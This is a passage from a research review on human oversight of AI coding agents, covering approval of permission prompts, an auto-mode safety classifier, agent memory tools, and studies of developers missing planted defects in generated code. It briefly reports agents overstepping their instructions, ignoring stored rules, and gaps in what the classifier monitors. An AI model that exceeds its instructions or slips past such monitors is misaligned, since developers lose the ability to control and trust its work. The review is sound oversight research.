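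Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and warns that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, two developers who each refuse 70 have the same 93% approval rate, even if one refuses all 20 dangerous requests and the other refuses none of them.

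| | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 50 of 980 | 20 of 20 | 93% |
| Developer who refuses at random | 69 of 980 | 1 of 20 | 93% |

Researchers can't tell from approval rates alone whether developers are paying attention. They also need to know which requests deserved a refusal. An approval rate can be high simply because most requests are fine, and a refusal doesn't always mean the request was harmful. One careful developer turned down 50 harmless requests because there was a better way to do the job.

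Anthropic later ran an experiment of this kind with 1,053 paid testers and reported it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. According to a commentary of the same title by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the experimenters replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The technology site 9to5Mac reports that the share fell to about 5% after 50 prompts, as one would expect if people tire of answering them. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked 89% of the commands.

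This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. Still, paid testers may have less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and the result supports a product decision Anthropic was announcing. A careful reviewer could do far better than the average tester. In an earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, and Anthropic acknowledged that someone who carefully approved every action would arguably be worse off with the automatic mode.

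The classifier also checks only for harmful actions, such as deleting shared data or sending code to an outside service. It doesn't review ordinary edits to files inside the project, so an agent could misunderstand who is allowed to cancel a booking and write the wrong rule into the code without the classifier flagging it. The automatic mode relieves developers of a task that most testers did badly, but they still have to monitor whether the agent is building the right thing.

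Willison accepts that the automatic mode is better than constant approvals, but would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. This leaves fewer things for a person or a classifier to monitor.

### Several agents at once

Approving each step becomes impractical when a developer runs several agents at once. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes human oversight as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

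The times Chen and colleagues measured suggest a rough limit on how many agents a developer can keep busy at once. Their successful participants spent 12.5 minutes of their own time on a task that took 27.9 minutes, and the agent ran for the other 15.4. A developer who spent all of those 15.4 minutes on other agents could keep about two agents in total busy (27.9 ÷ 12.5 ≈ 2.2), assuming that switching between them takes no time. The participants were also new to agents. A current agent that works longer between questions would raise the number, but it would also give the developer more to catch up on each time they returned to it.

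Parallel work creates conflicts that a developer can't see by looking at any one session. Suppose one agent decides to keep cancelled bookings in the database and mark them as cancelled, while another writes a report that counts every booking to measure how often each room is used. Each agent has done what it was told, but the report is wrong because it includes cancelled bookings. To catch this, the developer has to remember a decision from one session while reading the code from another. There is little direct evidence on how well developers do this.

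### Progress reports and shared memory

A developer who comes back to an agent after doing something else needs to find out what it did and what it assumed. A full log contains this information, but the amount of text put off the engineers in Catalan and colleagues' study. Catalan and colleagues suggest that agents use diagrams or speech instead, but they have not yet tested this. A shorter report may be inaccurate if the agent writes it, since agents can be wrong about what they have done.

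Developers also lose track of what an agent remembers. Many agents store preferences and project rules and apply them in later sessions. If a developer once told the agent to keep cancelled bookings, it may still have that rule, may have dropped it, or may be applying it to a different project. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, describe this with Nelson and Narens's two levels. The developer decides at the meta level what the agent should remember, but the agent stores and retrieves it at the object level, where the developer can't easily see it. Of the 12 developers they interviewed, 11 rarely looked at individual memory entries. One opened the list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines.

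The MemoSync system makes the agent's memory a record that both the developer and the agent can use. Before the agent starts, it proposes new entries and lists the ones it intends to apply, and the developer can change either list. While the agent works, it cites each entry it is following, next to a button that stops it. Afterwards, a separate check of the conversation reports whether the agent followed or violated each entry. This check can find violations that the agent didn't mention.

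Zhang and colleagues tested MemoSync with 132 people who each built parts of two web applications. One group used MemoSync, another had an agent that managed its memory automatically, and the third shared an editable text file with the agent. The MemoSync group earned 59.8% of the available points for their software, compared with 47.7% for automatic memory and 51.1% for the text file. The MemoSync group also inspected the memory about 70 times on average, compared with fewer than ten times in the other groups, but didn't report a higher workload. Some of that inspection was built into the procedure, so the higher count isn't evidence of greater curiosity.

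It is less clear that they became better at monitoring. After each session, participants saw every entry in the agent's memory and rated how completely they thought the agent remembered it. The MemoSync group scored 93.6% for accuracy, compared with 87.1% for automatic memory and 76.2% for the text file. But the agent had stored every entry, so a participant who always gave the top rating would have scored 100%. The score rises with confidence and can't measure resolution, because there were no forgotten entries to tell apart from the remembered ones. When participants also had to say whether an entry applied to one session, one project or all their work, the MemoSync group's lead over automatic memory was no longer statistically significant. The MemoSync group's software was also better from the first session, when little memory had built up, so part of the benefit may have come from how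 MemoSync chose information for the agent rather than from the developers' oversight.

In a week-long trial, nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects. Six of them let the agent run for longer stretches as the week went on. One developer stopped the agent as soon as it cited the wrong entry, an error that would have been hard to spot in a long log. The two who switched projects most often found that MemoSync carried information between parallel sessions, which would help with a conflict like the one over cancelled bookings.

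Several developers wanted fewer confirmations, especially for simple instructions and preferences they had already stated. One developer left the agent running while writing a paper and later learned from MemoSync's check that the agent had ignored an entry, a mistake the developer would otherwise have missed. This developer wanted MemoSync to fix such mistakes without asking. That would avoid an interruption, but unless MemoSync also reported the fix, the developer wouldn't know that the agent had ignored the entry.

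## How well do developers judge whether generated code is correct?

When the tool stops, the developer has to decide whether to accept the code. Acceptance rates alone don't measure how well developers make this decision, because researchers also need to know which code was wrong. In an ordinary project, nobody knows that until a bug turns up, so experimenters plant the defects themselves.

### Six tasks with planted defects

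In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 Python programmers six short tasks. For each task, participants asked a coding agent to write one function that met a written list of requirements. The agent edited the file directly, and participants could then read and change the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass hidden automated checks before they could move on, but they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

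The researchers controlled what the agent produced in six tasks. Its code was correct in two tasks and contained a silent defect in two others. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds, in varying order. Before the second round, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

The silent defects were small mistakes of a kind that programmers also make by hand:

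| Function | Silent defect | Test that exposes it | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Back-to-back classes become one block | Two classes that share a boundary | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | A member who attends two classes appears on only one list | One member checked into two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | The first reading in the log counts, not the latest | Two readings out of time order | 4 of 12 |
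| Order a waitlist | A member's first listed request counts, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge tags that differ only in capitals | The final sort separates them again | The tags "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Add up each member's charges | Refunds have no effect | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. The most commonly missed defect was in the room-booking function, where the agent had already made the wrong choice between "less than" and "less than or equal to". 11 of 12 participants left that error in the code they submitted.

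### Where the checking broke down

In the billing task, a sensible check could still miss the defect. The function had to add approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's code left out refunds too. If a member paid $50 and got $50 back, the code returned $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the example from the instructions wouldn't necessarily expose this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, even though handling those was a real requirement. The participant had to test a refund or notice the mistake while reading the code.

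Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each of the 71 cases got:

| Stage reached | All 71 cases | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
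| Fixed it by this route | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Participants fixed the two extra defects by other routes, at least one of them by inspecting the code directly.

Almost everyone checked something, so laziness isn't a good explanation for the failures. In six cases, the participant relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what for. So in about two-thirds of the failures, the participant hadn't examined any particular risk. In five more cases, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant. In the last four, they recognized the problem but didn't manage to fix it.

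Choosing what to test was thus much harder than interpreting the result. When participants had evidence that revealed the defect, they recognized it 30 times out of 35. People who can devise the right test may also be better at reading its output, so the recognition rate might be lower if everyone were given the same test. One successful participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, and ran a test that did. Others delegated the choice of tests, including one who asked the agent to write the tests and then ran them. This helps only if the agent has understood the requirement that its code might have broken.

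The boundaries between these stages are somewhat uncertain. One researcher classified all the messages and test runs. A second independently classified about a quarter of them and agreed 75% of the time. Careful reading also leaves little trace in a log, so a participant who studied the code for three minutes and still missed the error may look like one who hardly checked.

### High confidence in right and wrong code

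After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or a 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 missed defects with a rating. Participants were slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it, with average ratings of 4.30 and 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second.

Participants weren't necessarily overconfident overall, because they also did four tasks without a silent defect. If their final code was correct in all four, about 80% of their solutions in the whole experiment were correct. Someone who rated every solution 4 out of 5 could then have had roughly the right confidence on average, although 80% is an upper limit and a rating of 4 doesn't literally mean an 80% probability. Their ratings would still have lacked resolution. Like Developer A, who gave ten suggestions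 the same rating, they couldn't have used their confidence to decide which solutions needed another look.

Participants were more aware of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work than their confidence ratings would suggest. Their thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. A person who felt less thorough than usual therefore had some reason to keep checking, yet remained confident. However, the rating may be less useful as a warning than it appears, because people gave it after the task, and finding a bug is itself a good reason to believe one has checked thoroughly.

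Time on task has the same problem. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, but the longer time includes the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% compared with 43%), as expected if they were reading and thinking. A tool that measured engagement by counting keystrokes could misclassify this as inattention. Smart glasses and a watch recorded eye movements, heart activity and breathing, but none of these reliably distinguished fixed defects from missed ones.

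### Skill, feedback and complacency

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Frequent use of agents may teach people to delegate without teaching them to find mistakes, particularly if nobody tells them about the mistakes they miss.

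Participants in this experiment learned about their mistakes between the rounds, and the share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make an extra check in the second round, but their checks exposed the defect more often and they were better at recognizing it. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

Feedback probably contributed to the improvement, but the experiment had no group that received no feedback, so practice could account for some of the gain. Participants also had reason to suspect a trick. One who failed a task despite feeling good about all three concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". A developer at work rarely gets such a clear warning within the hour, since the bug report may arrive months later and go to someone else.

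A visible failure is a more common warning. Participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether the failed checks came earlier or later in the round. But timing seemed to matter among those who had already seen a failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after the failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

This fits automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely after it has worked reliably. Researchers have seen it with older kinds of automation, but the evidence that a single success is enough to cause it is weak. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the difference emerged when Dissanayake and colleagues split up a comparison that had shown no effect overall. It remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but they themselves call it suggestive. Their interviews with 12 other AI users make the general pattern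 plausible. One described checking the tool's work at first and stopping once it was clearly "doing a good job".

### Judging a claim about code instead of the code

A short statement of what code should do might be easier to read than the code itself. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge such statements. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. The assertions tested described a function's result, for example that a returned list is sorted. The 86 participants, about two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions written by a language model and could assume that the function itself was correct.

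Developers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no higher when their judgement was right than when it was wrong.

Participants could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent, even though they caught just 49% of the incorrect ones. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so with equal numbers of each they would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also leaned toward accepting, which raised their score on correct assertions and lowered it on incorrect ones. This tendency may be reasonable with a tool that is usually right, but it is a problem when developers read assertions to catch the tool's mistakes.

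The assertion with the largest gap concerned a function that finds the numbers two lists have in common and returns each one once. The incorrect version of the assertion built the expected answer from the first list without removing duplicates. If the first list contains the number 1 twice and the second contains it once, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. The assertion works when the first list has no duplicates. Only 10% of participants who saw this version rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. As with the refund, a person has to think of a particular input to see the error.

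Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong, they used an input that would make it fail. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. This may explain why so many people in *Looks Fine to Me* stopped at generic checks. If people look for a counterexample mainly once they have doubts, they will often skip the test that would expose an error in fluent code that raises no doubts. The programmers misjudged the assertion in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition, but in only 4 of the other 38.

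Kaufman and colleagues preregistered the prediction that explanations in plain English would help. Some participants saw an explanation that matched the assertion exactly, while others saw one that was too strict, too loose or wrong, or saw none. Even the exact explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over having none, although people spent longer on the task. Explanations that left out part of the assertion were the most troubling, because participants who saw them were less accurate than those who saw exact explanations and more confident than those who saw none (4.25 compared with 3.99). People may feel they understand the code after reading an incomplete summary because the summary is easier to follow.

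Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy in this study, unlike in *Looks Fine to Me*. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could run the code, which may explain the difference if experience helps more with devising tests than with checking logic by eye. This is a guess, since the studies differed in many other ways. The assertions in this study came from older models and described single functions. A current model would write fewer bad assertions, but the remaining errors wouldn't necessarily be easier to see.

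### An early warning from security

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) supports the idea that coding tools make people overconfident. The researchers gave 47 people five security-related tasks, such as encrypting text or opening a file only if it is inside a permitted folder. They randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. Participants with the assistant wrote insecure code more often on four of the five tasks and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

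Security flaws are often silent defects. A function that opens files can work correctly for every ordinary path and still let an attacker use a specially written path to reach files outside the permitted folder. A comparison group working without AI is valuable because people are often overconfident about code they wrote themselves. Neither *Looks Fine to Me* nor the assertion study had such a group, so they can't show whether generated code makes developers' judgement worse.

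The result is now mostly of historical interest. The model is several generations old, only 15% of participants were professionals, and the control group was small. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes a milder result from the same period, in which Sandoval and colleagues found that programmers with an assistant introduced only about 10% more security bugs in C code. The amount of insecure code will have changed with the models, but it would take a new experiment to show whether users have become better at recognizing it.

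### Do developers check less at work?

Developers at work have more to lose than participants in a laboratory, and colleagues and automated tests may catch what they miss. They usually submit changes as pull requests, proposals that other people can review before the code is added to the project. Public pull requests leave a record, so researchers can look for complacency on a much larger scale. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) presents AIDev, a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests by coding agents.

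In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) used this dataset to follow 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted agents. After adoption, their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as the theory of automation complacency predicts. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity.

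Comparing projects with and without agents separates the effect of agents from changes that affect all projects. If approval rates rose by 10 points in projects with agents and by 9 points in projects without them, only the 1-point difference could count as evidence about agents. Awan attributes the laxer reviews to wider changes in software development. Automation may displace human attention even without agents. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that human review of test code declined in two large projects, Spark and Pandas, after they adopted a service that runs checks automatically.

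Awan also found no fall in developers' coding effort. Testing increased slightly and pull request descriptions became 77% longer, but agents can write both, so the increases may not reflect more human thought. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), which compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI, found no broad change in testing and no evidence of a general decline in code quality. The control developers in Awan's study may also have used AI privately, for example by copying code from a chatbot. If so, an effect of AI could appear in both groups and look like a wider trend.

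Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, reached a less reassuring conclusion from AIDev. They followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Meanwhile, approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient toward everyone.

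Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but keep inspecting the code as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, because if agents' code improved, reviewers would find less to comment on even if they read every line. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and that all four agents they compared received updates during the period. Their result doesn't contradict Awan's, because Awan compared developers with and without agents, while Yu and colleagues compared agents' work with people's. Neither study shows how many of the approved changes were wrong.

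A few accounts that submit many pull requests can also distort the average review rate, making it look as if developers in general have stopped reviewing. In a set of AI research and development projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Accounts that submitted large numbers of pull requests with automated tools had much lower review rates.

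Developers report being stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 61% said they demanded more evidence for pull requests written by AI. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human one. More than half (55%) would approve AI code after reasoning through the critical cases themselves, a skill similar to the one that participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often lacked. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers accepted or rejected code changes. Labelling a change as AI-written made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. Developers' stated policies may therefore overstate how differently they treat AI code in practice.

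Another survey suggests that the extra scrutiny has gaps. Of the 116 respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it, and 27% used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program automatically. Nearly all (99%) had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. But most experienced programmers could say the same of a colleague's code, and even a developer with excellent judgement can miss one bug in several years.

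### How scientists check generated code

Scientists who write their own programs often work without the reviewers and test suites that a software company would provide. They may also be unable to tell from the output whether the code is right, because they wrote the program to find out something they don't know. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly from people at American universities. Each person described one recent task, how they used an AI tool for it and how they decided the result was acceptable.

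Running the code was the most common check, mentioned in 53% of usable accounts. Others inspected the output (23%) or read the code (19%). Only about 3% mentioned an automated test suite, and 2% mentioned a review by someone else. These percentages are minimums, since people who wrote "I ran it" may have done more, but the person who asked for the code was usually the only one who judged it.

Running the code is a sufficient check for some tasks but not others. If a researcher asks for thicker lines on a graph, looking at the graph is enough, and one respondent called such a result "literally visually validated". But a graph can look right even when the code has silently dropped half of the data. Some respondents guarded against this by making small data files for which they already knew the answer. Like the equal charge and refund in the billing task, these files gave them a known result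 to compare with the output. Asking the same tool to explain its code doesn't provide that independent evidence.

Respondents were more confident in their own evaluation of the code when they were more confident in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). Their confidence was not reliably related to which checks they reported, or how many. The correlation with confidence in the tool is worrying because people might be trusting the tool instead of checking its code. But O'Brien and colleagues can't rule out that the short written accounts recorded people's checks too crudely to reveal a relationship between checking and confidence. They also couldn't find out whether the code was correct, so they can't tell whether confident respondents were wrong more often.

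Programmers reported similar checks regardless of experience, but their confidence differed. Those with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves for the task they described, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more. The less experienced group was probably using AI for work they couldn't yet do alone. If so, they relied most on the tool's code when they were least able to judge it. Most respondents used chatbots rather than agents that run and test code, so their habits may have changed since.

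### What planted defects leave unknown about stronger agents

The 39% success rate in *Looks Fine to Me* depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, so it can't tell us how often developers miss bugs in general. If all six tasks had resembled the billing one, the rate might have been 75%, and if they had all resembled the one about back-to-back classes, it might have been 8%. The experiment does show that confident programmers can miss defects they had the means to find, and it shows where their checks went wrong.

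Stronger agents will make fewer of these textbook mistakes, especially when they have a complete list of requirements. Their remaining errors may come more often from requirements that nobody wrote down, such as who may cancel a manager's booking. These errors could be harder to catch than the planted defects, because the developer has no list to check the code against. But developers know their own projects far better than participants know a task they have just read, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Laboratory results could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well developers judge code in real work.

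Task length also matters. Each of the six tasks concerned a single function, so participants could have read the whole program. When an agent edits twenty files, the developer has to choose which ones to read, and a defect may come from how two of them interact. Singh and colleagues' finding about complex code suggests that people would miss more defects in longer tasks, but it concerned individual changes, not hours of an agent's work. A longer task also gives the agent more chances to run tests and correct its mistakes before anyone reviews the code.

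Finally, silent defects were unusually common in the experiment, where they affected a third of the tasks. If a careful check takes an extra five minutes, a developer would spend 15 minutes on extra checks for each defect present. If only one task in 50 contained a silent defect, that would rise to more than four hours. The time might be well spent on software that bills customers but not on a prototype, so a developer who checks less as agents improve isn't necessarily complacent. But developers need to know roughly how often the agent is wrong to judge how far to cut back, and silent defects are by definition missing from their count of its errors.

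## Do coding tools reduce mental effort or move it?

A tool that writes the room-booking function saves the developer the typing but leaves them with code to check. The tool reduces their total effort if checking the code takes less effort than writing it would have, and adds to it if checking takes more.

In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers solved problems with and without a language model. Writing code by hand made up 99.3% of their implementation activity without the model and 48.2% with it. They checked their work often and briefly when working without the model, but using it got them through the earlier stages faster and left more time for verification and debugging. Of the 16 who had the model write the solution, 11 spent the verification stage reading the code to see whether it was good and whether it followed the approach they had in mind. These figures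 don't measure how hard the programmers were thinking.

Checking can also become a larger share of the work without taking more time. Suppose a developer used to write code for six hours a day and review it for two. If a tool cuts the writing to two hours, reviewing still takes two hours but rises from a quarter of the work to half. Vella and Blincoe (2026) found something like this in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, which surveyed developers at two points in time. Developers described moving from doing the work to supervising it, but their ratings showed a changed balance between creating and verifying, not an increase in reviewing.

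### An index of checking and repair

Fan, Liu and colleagues tried to directly measure the work of checking in *When Help Hurts*, a 2026 paper for CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, 60 participants worked on three Python tasks. The experiment compared inline completions, chat, a structured mode that draws out the programmer's request in a set format, and no AI. Every AI condition used the same model, so model quality can't explain the differences between interfaces.

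AI lowered workload, sped up the tasks and made the solutions more correct. Stress and fatigue still rose from task to task, and Fan and colleagues attribute part of the rise to verification load. They measure this load with an index that combines five traces of a programmer's activity. Each trace can be high because checking is hard, but also for other reasons:

| Part of the index | What it broadly captures | Another reason it might be high |
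|---|---|---|
| Failures | Attempts that don't work | The programmer made the mistake, not the tool |
| Time to first compile | How long it takes to get a first version that can run | The programmer planned carefully before starting |
| Churn | Code that the programmer adds and then changes or removes | The programmer tried two designs on purpose |
| Pauses | Stretches without activity | The programmer took a break |
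| Switches | Moves between activities, such as editing and reading a chat | The programmer looked something up |

The index doesn't depend on the type of tool, so Fan and colleagues could also calculate it for people working without AI. This allows a fair comparison, but it means the index includes ordinary debugging as well as checking generated code.

A low score isn't necessarily good either. A programmer who immediately accepts the booking function with its silent defect has no failures, no churn and few pauses. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who fixed a silent defect spent a larger share of the task not typing than those who missed it. A tool designed only to lower the index might therefore discourage the reading and thinking that help programmers find defects. The index is more useful alongside a measure of whether the final code is correct, which this experiment also included.

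Verification load differed between inline completions, chat and structured requests, and with the complexity of the task, and the programmer's expertise affected this pattern. Chat probably causes more switches, because the programmer has to move between the conversation and the code. A structured request might delay the first running version but prevent some failures. Inline completions keep the programmer in the editor but require frequent small decisions. Two modes could have the same total load for different reasons, so designers need to look at its separate parts.

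Fan and colleagues found that verification load "partially mediates" the increases in stress and fatigue, meaning that it accounts for some, but not all, of those increases. Suppose that over a session, fatigue rises by 10 points and verification load rises by 2 units, and that each extra unit goes with 3 more points of fatigue among people at the same stage. Verification load would then account for 6 of the 10 points (2 × 3). The other 4 would come from other causes, such as boredom or sitting still for too long.

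This calculation can't show whether a high index causes fatigue, results from it, or both. The experimenters chose which interface people used but didn't control how many failures or pauses they had, and tired people make more mistakes and pause more often. A stronger test would vary the amount of checking directly, for instance by planting more defects in some participants' code, and then compare how tired people became.

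The tasks were also self-contained, and almost all the data came from a single session, apart from a small check the next day. Participants were not allowed to use tools that could draw on the files of a larger project. Such tools might save a developer much of the work of explaining the project, but they would produce code that takes longer to check.

### Effort that people may not notice

Most studies measure load by self-report, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration after a task. It is easy to administer and records how the work felt, which matters in itself. But people answer from memory, and they may be bad at judging their own effort, which is itself a metacognitive task.

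*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) compared this questionnaire with a reaction-time test. A small motor on the participant's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the participant responded by pressing a button worn on the thumb. The more attention the main task takes, the slower people are to press. Researchers have long used this method to study distracted drivers.

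Twenty computer science students each read six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines. For three of the programs, they could use the Gemini chatbot on a second screen. After each program, they answered four questions about it without AI. Their reactions were 11.2% slower in the tasks with AI, but their workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire didn't differ significantly. Their comprehension scores were nearly the same, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. Many answered every question correctly, so the quiz could hardly have detected a benefit from AI.

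White and colleagues attribute the slower reactions to participants having to read the code and judge what the chatbot told them about it at the same time. The researchers excluded the moments when participants were writing prompts, so typing doesn't explain the slowdown. Reactions were 12.7% slower during reading and still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when the chatbot was gone. About a quarter of participants let the chatbot's explanations replace reading the code, so they may have postponed the work of understanding it until the quiz, when the code was still on screen.

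It is less certain that participants failed to notice the extra effort. Each gave six questionnaire ratings but about 400 usable button presses, so the experiment could detect a much smaller change in reaction time than in reported effort. The statistical model also accounted for differences in people's overall speed but not in how much AI slowed them, which can make a result from 20 people look more certain than it is. Half of the students had rarely or never used language models, and the extra load might shrink with practice.

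Even so, an unchanged questionnaire score is weak evidence that a tool adds no load. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that MemoSync users inspected the agent's memory far more often but did not report a higher workload. The extra monitoring may have taken little effort, or the questionnaire may not have captured the effort it took.

### Four days at SAP

Researchers have also measured load during ordinary work. In spring 2025, 22 employees of the software company SAP, nearly all of them developers, took part in a four-day study at two sites in California. They did assigned tasks on the first and last days and their normal work in between. Three papers report on this same group, so agreement among the papers isn't independent confirmation.

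In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2026), developers did set tasks that included coding, debugging, writing tests and summarizing a meeting. They reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX when they used only Copilot's chat or only its suggestions in the code than when they worked without Copilot. They reported no such reduction when they used both on the same task. The paper suggests that switching between the two takes effort. But developers chose how to use Copilot, and those who were struggling with one method were probably more likely to try the other.

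During normal work, the pattern reversed, and developers rated their mental load higher on tasks they did with AI. They kept a paper diary of 445 tasks, 120 of them done with AI, and recorded each task's start and end times, whether they had used AI, and their mental load on a scale from 1 to 7.

Part of this gap arose because developers used AI for demanding work. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, a second paper by Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), reports that developers used AI in 55% of tasks that were mainly development, but in only 8% of tasks that were mainly collaboration. The average load was 4.57 for development and 3.30 for collaboration. Within development tasks alone, which is a fairer comparison, the average load was 4.72 with AI and 4.14 without. Productivity ratings for these tasks didn't differ significantly with and without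 AI.

*Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 21 of the developers, adjusting for the type and length of each task, and found that load was still about one point higher on tasks with AI. The type of task explained more of the variation in load than AI use did, and load rose by about 0.4 points with each extra hour of work. The one-point estimate rests on the assumption that AI makes the same difference to every type of task, but developers rarely used AI outside development, so the gap of about 0.6 points is probably a better guide for programming.

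Neither figure proves that AI raised the load. Developers may have turned to AI when a programming task was unusually hard, and the analysis can't correct for that because the diary entries recorded only "development". The researchers had also encouraged everyone to use AI for at least an hour a day, so some may have used it on tasks it didn't suit.

However, the contrast with the set tasks could be real, because those were small problems that needed no knowledge of a larger project. At work, a developer also has to explain the project to the tool and fit its output into the existing code. When asked in general terms, the same developers tended to agree that working with AI takes less mental effort. People answering a general question may think of the tedious work that a tool removed, while a diary also records the time they spent correcting its output.

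### What a wristband can add

The SAP developers wore a wristband that recorded their heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature. In laboratories, such signals can distinguish easy mental tasks from hard ones. Unlike questionnaires, they don't interrupt work or depend on memory.

At SAP, physiological signals did little to help explain load ratings. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues derived 11 measures from the signals and tested whether each helped to explain the ratings beyond the type of task, its length and whether the developer had used AI. Those three factors explained about 32% of the variation in ratings. Only the variability of skin temperature reliably improved on this, adding 1.4 percentage points. Combining the signals added 1.9 points. The temperature result was no longer significant when the researchers grouped the ratings into low, medium and high. Their earlier field study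 had linked load to average skin temperature, but that measure did not help explain the ratings this time.

Steadier skin temperature was associated with higher load, but perhaps only because people sit still when they concentrate. Heart activity and sweating also respond to movement, mood and room temperature. The study could have missed small effects, and it judged the sensors against the developers' own ratings. If those ratings miss some of the load, as White and colleagues suspect, a sensor that detected the missing load would appear to be wrong.

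Laboratory equipment can record more. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) combined recordings of brain activity, eye movements, skin conductance and heart rhythm with the NASA-TLX and a performance score. Such equipment is hard to use during a normal working week because it needs careful calibration and is sensitive to noise.

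### Tired by the tool or by the targets?

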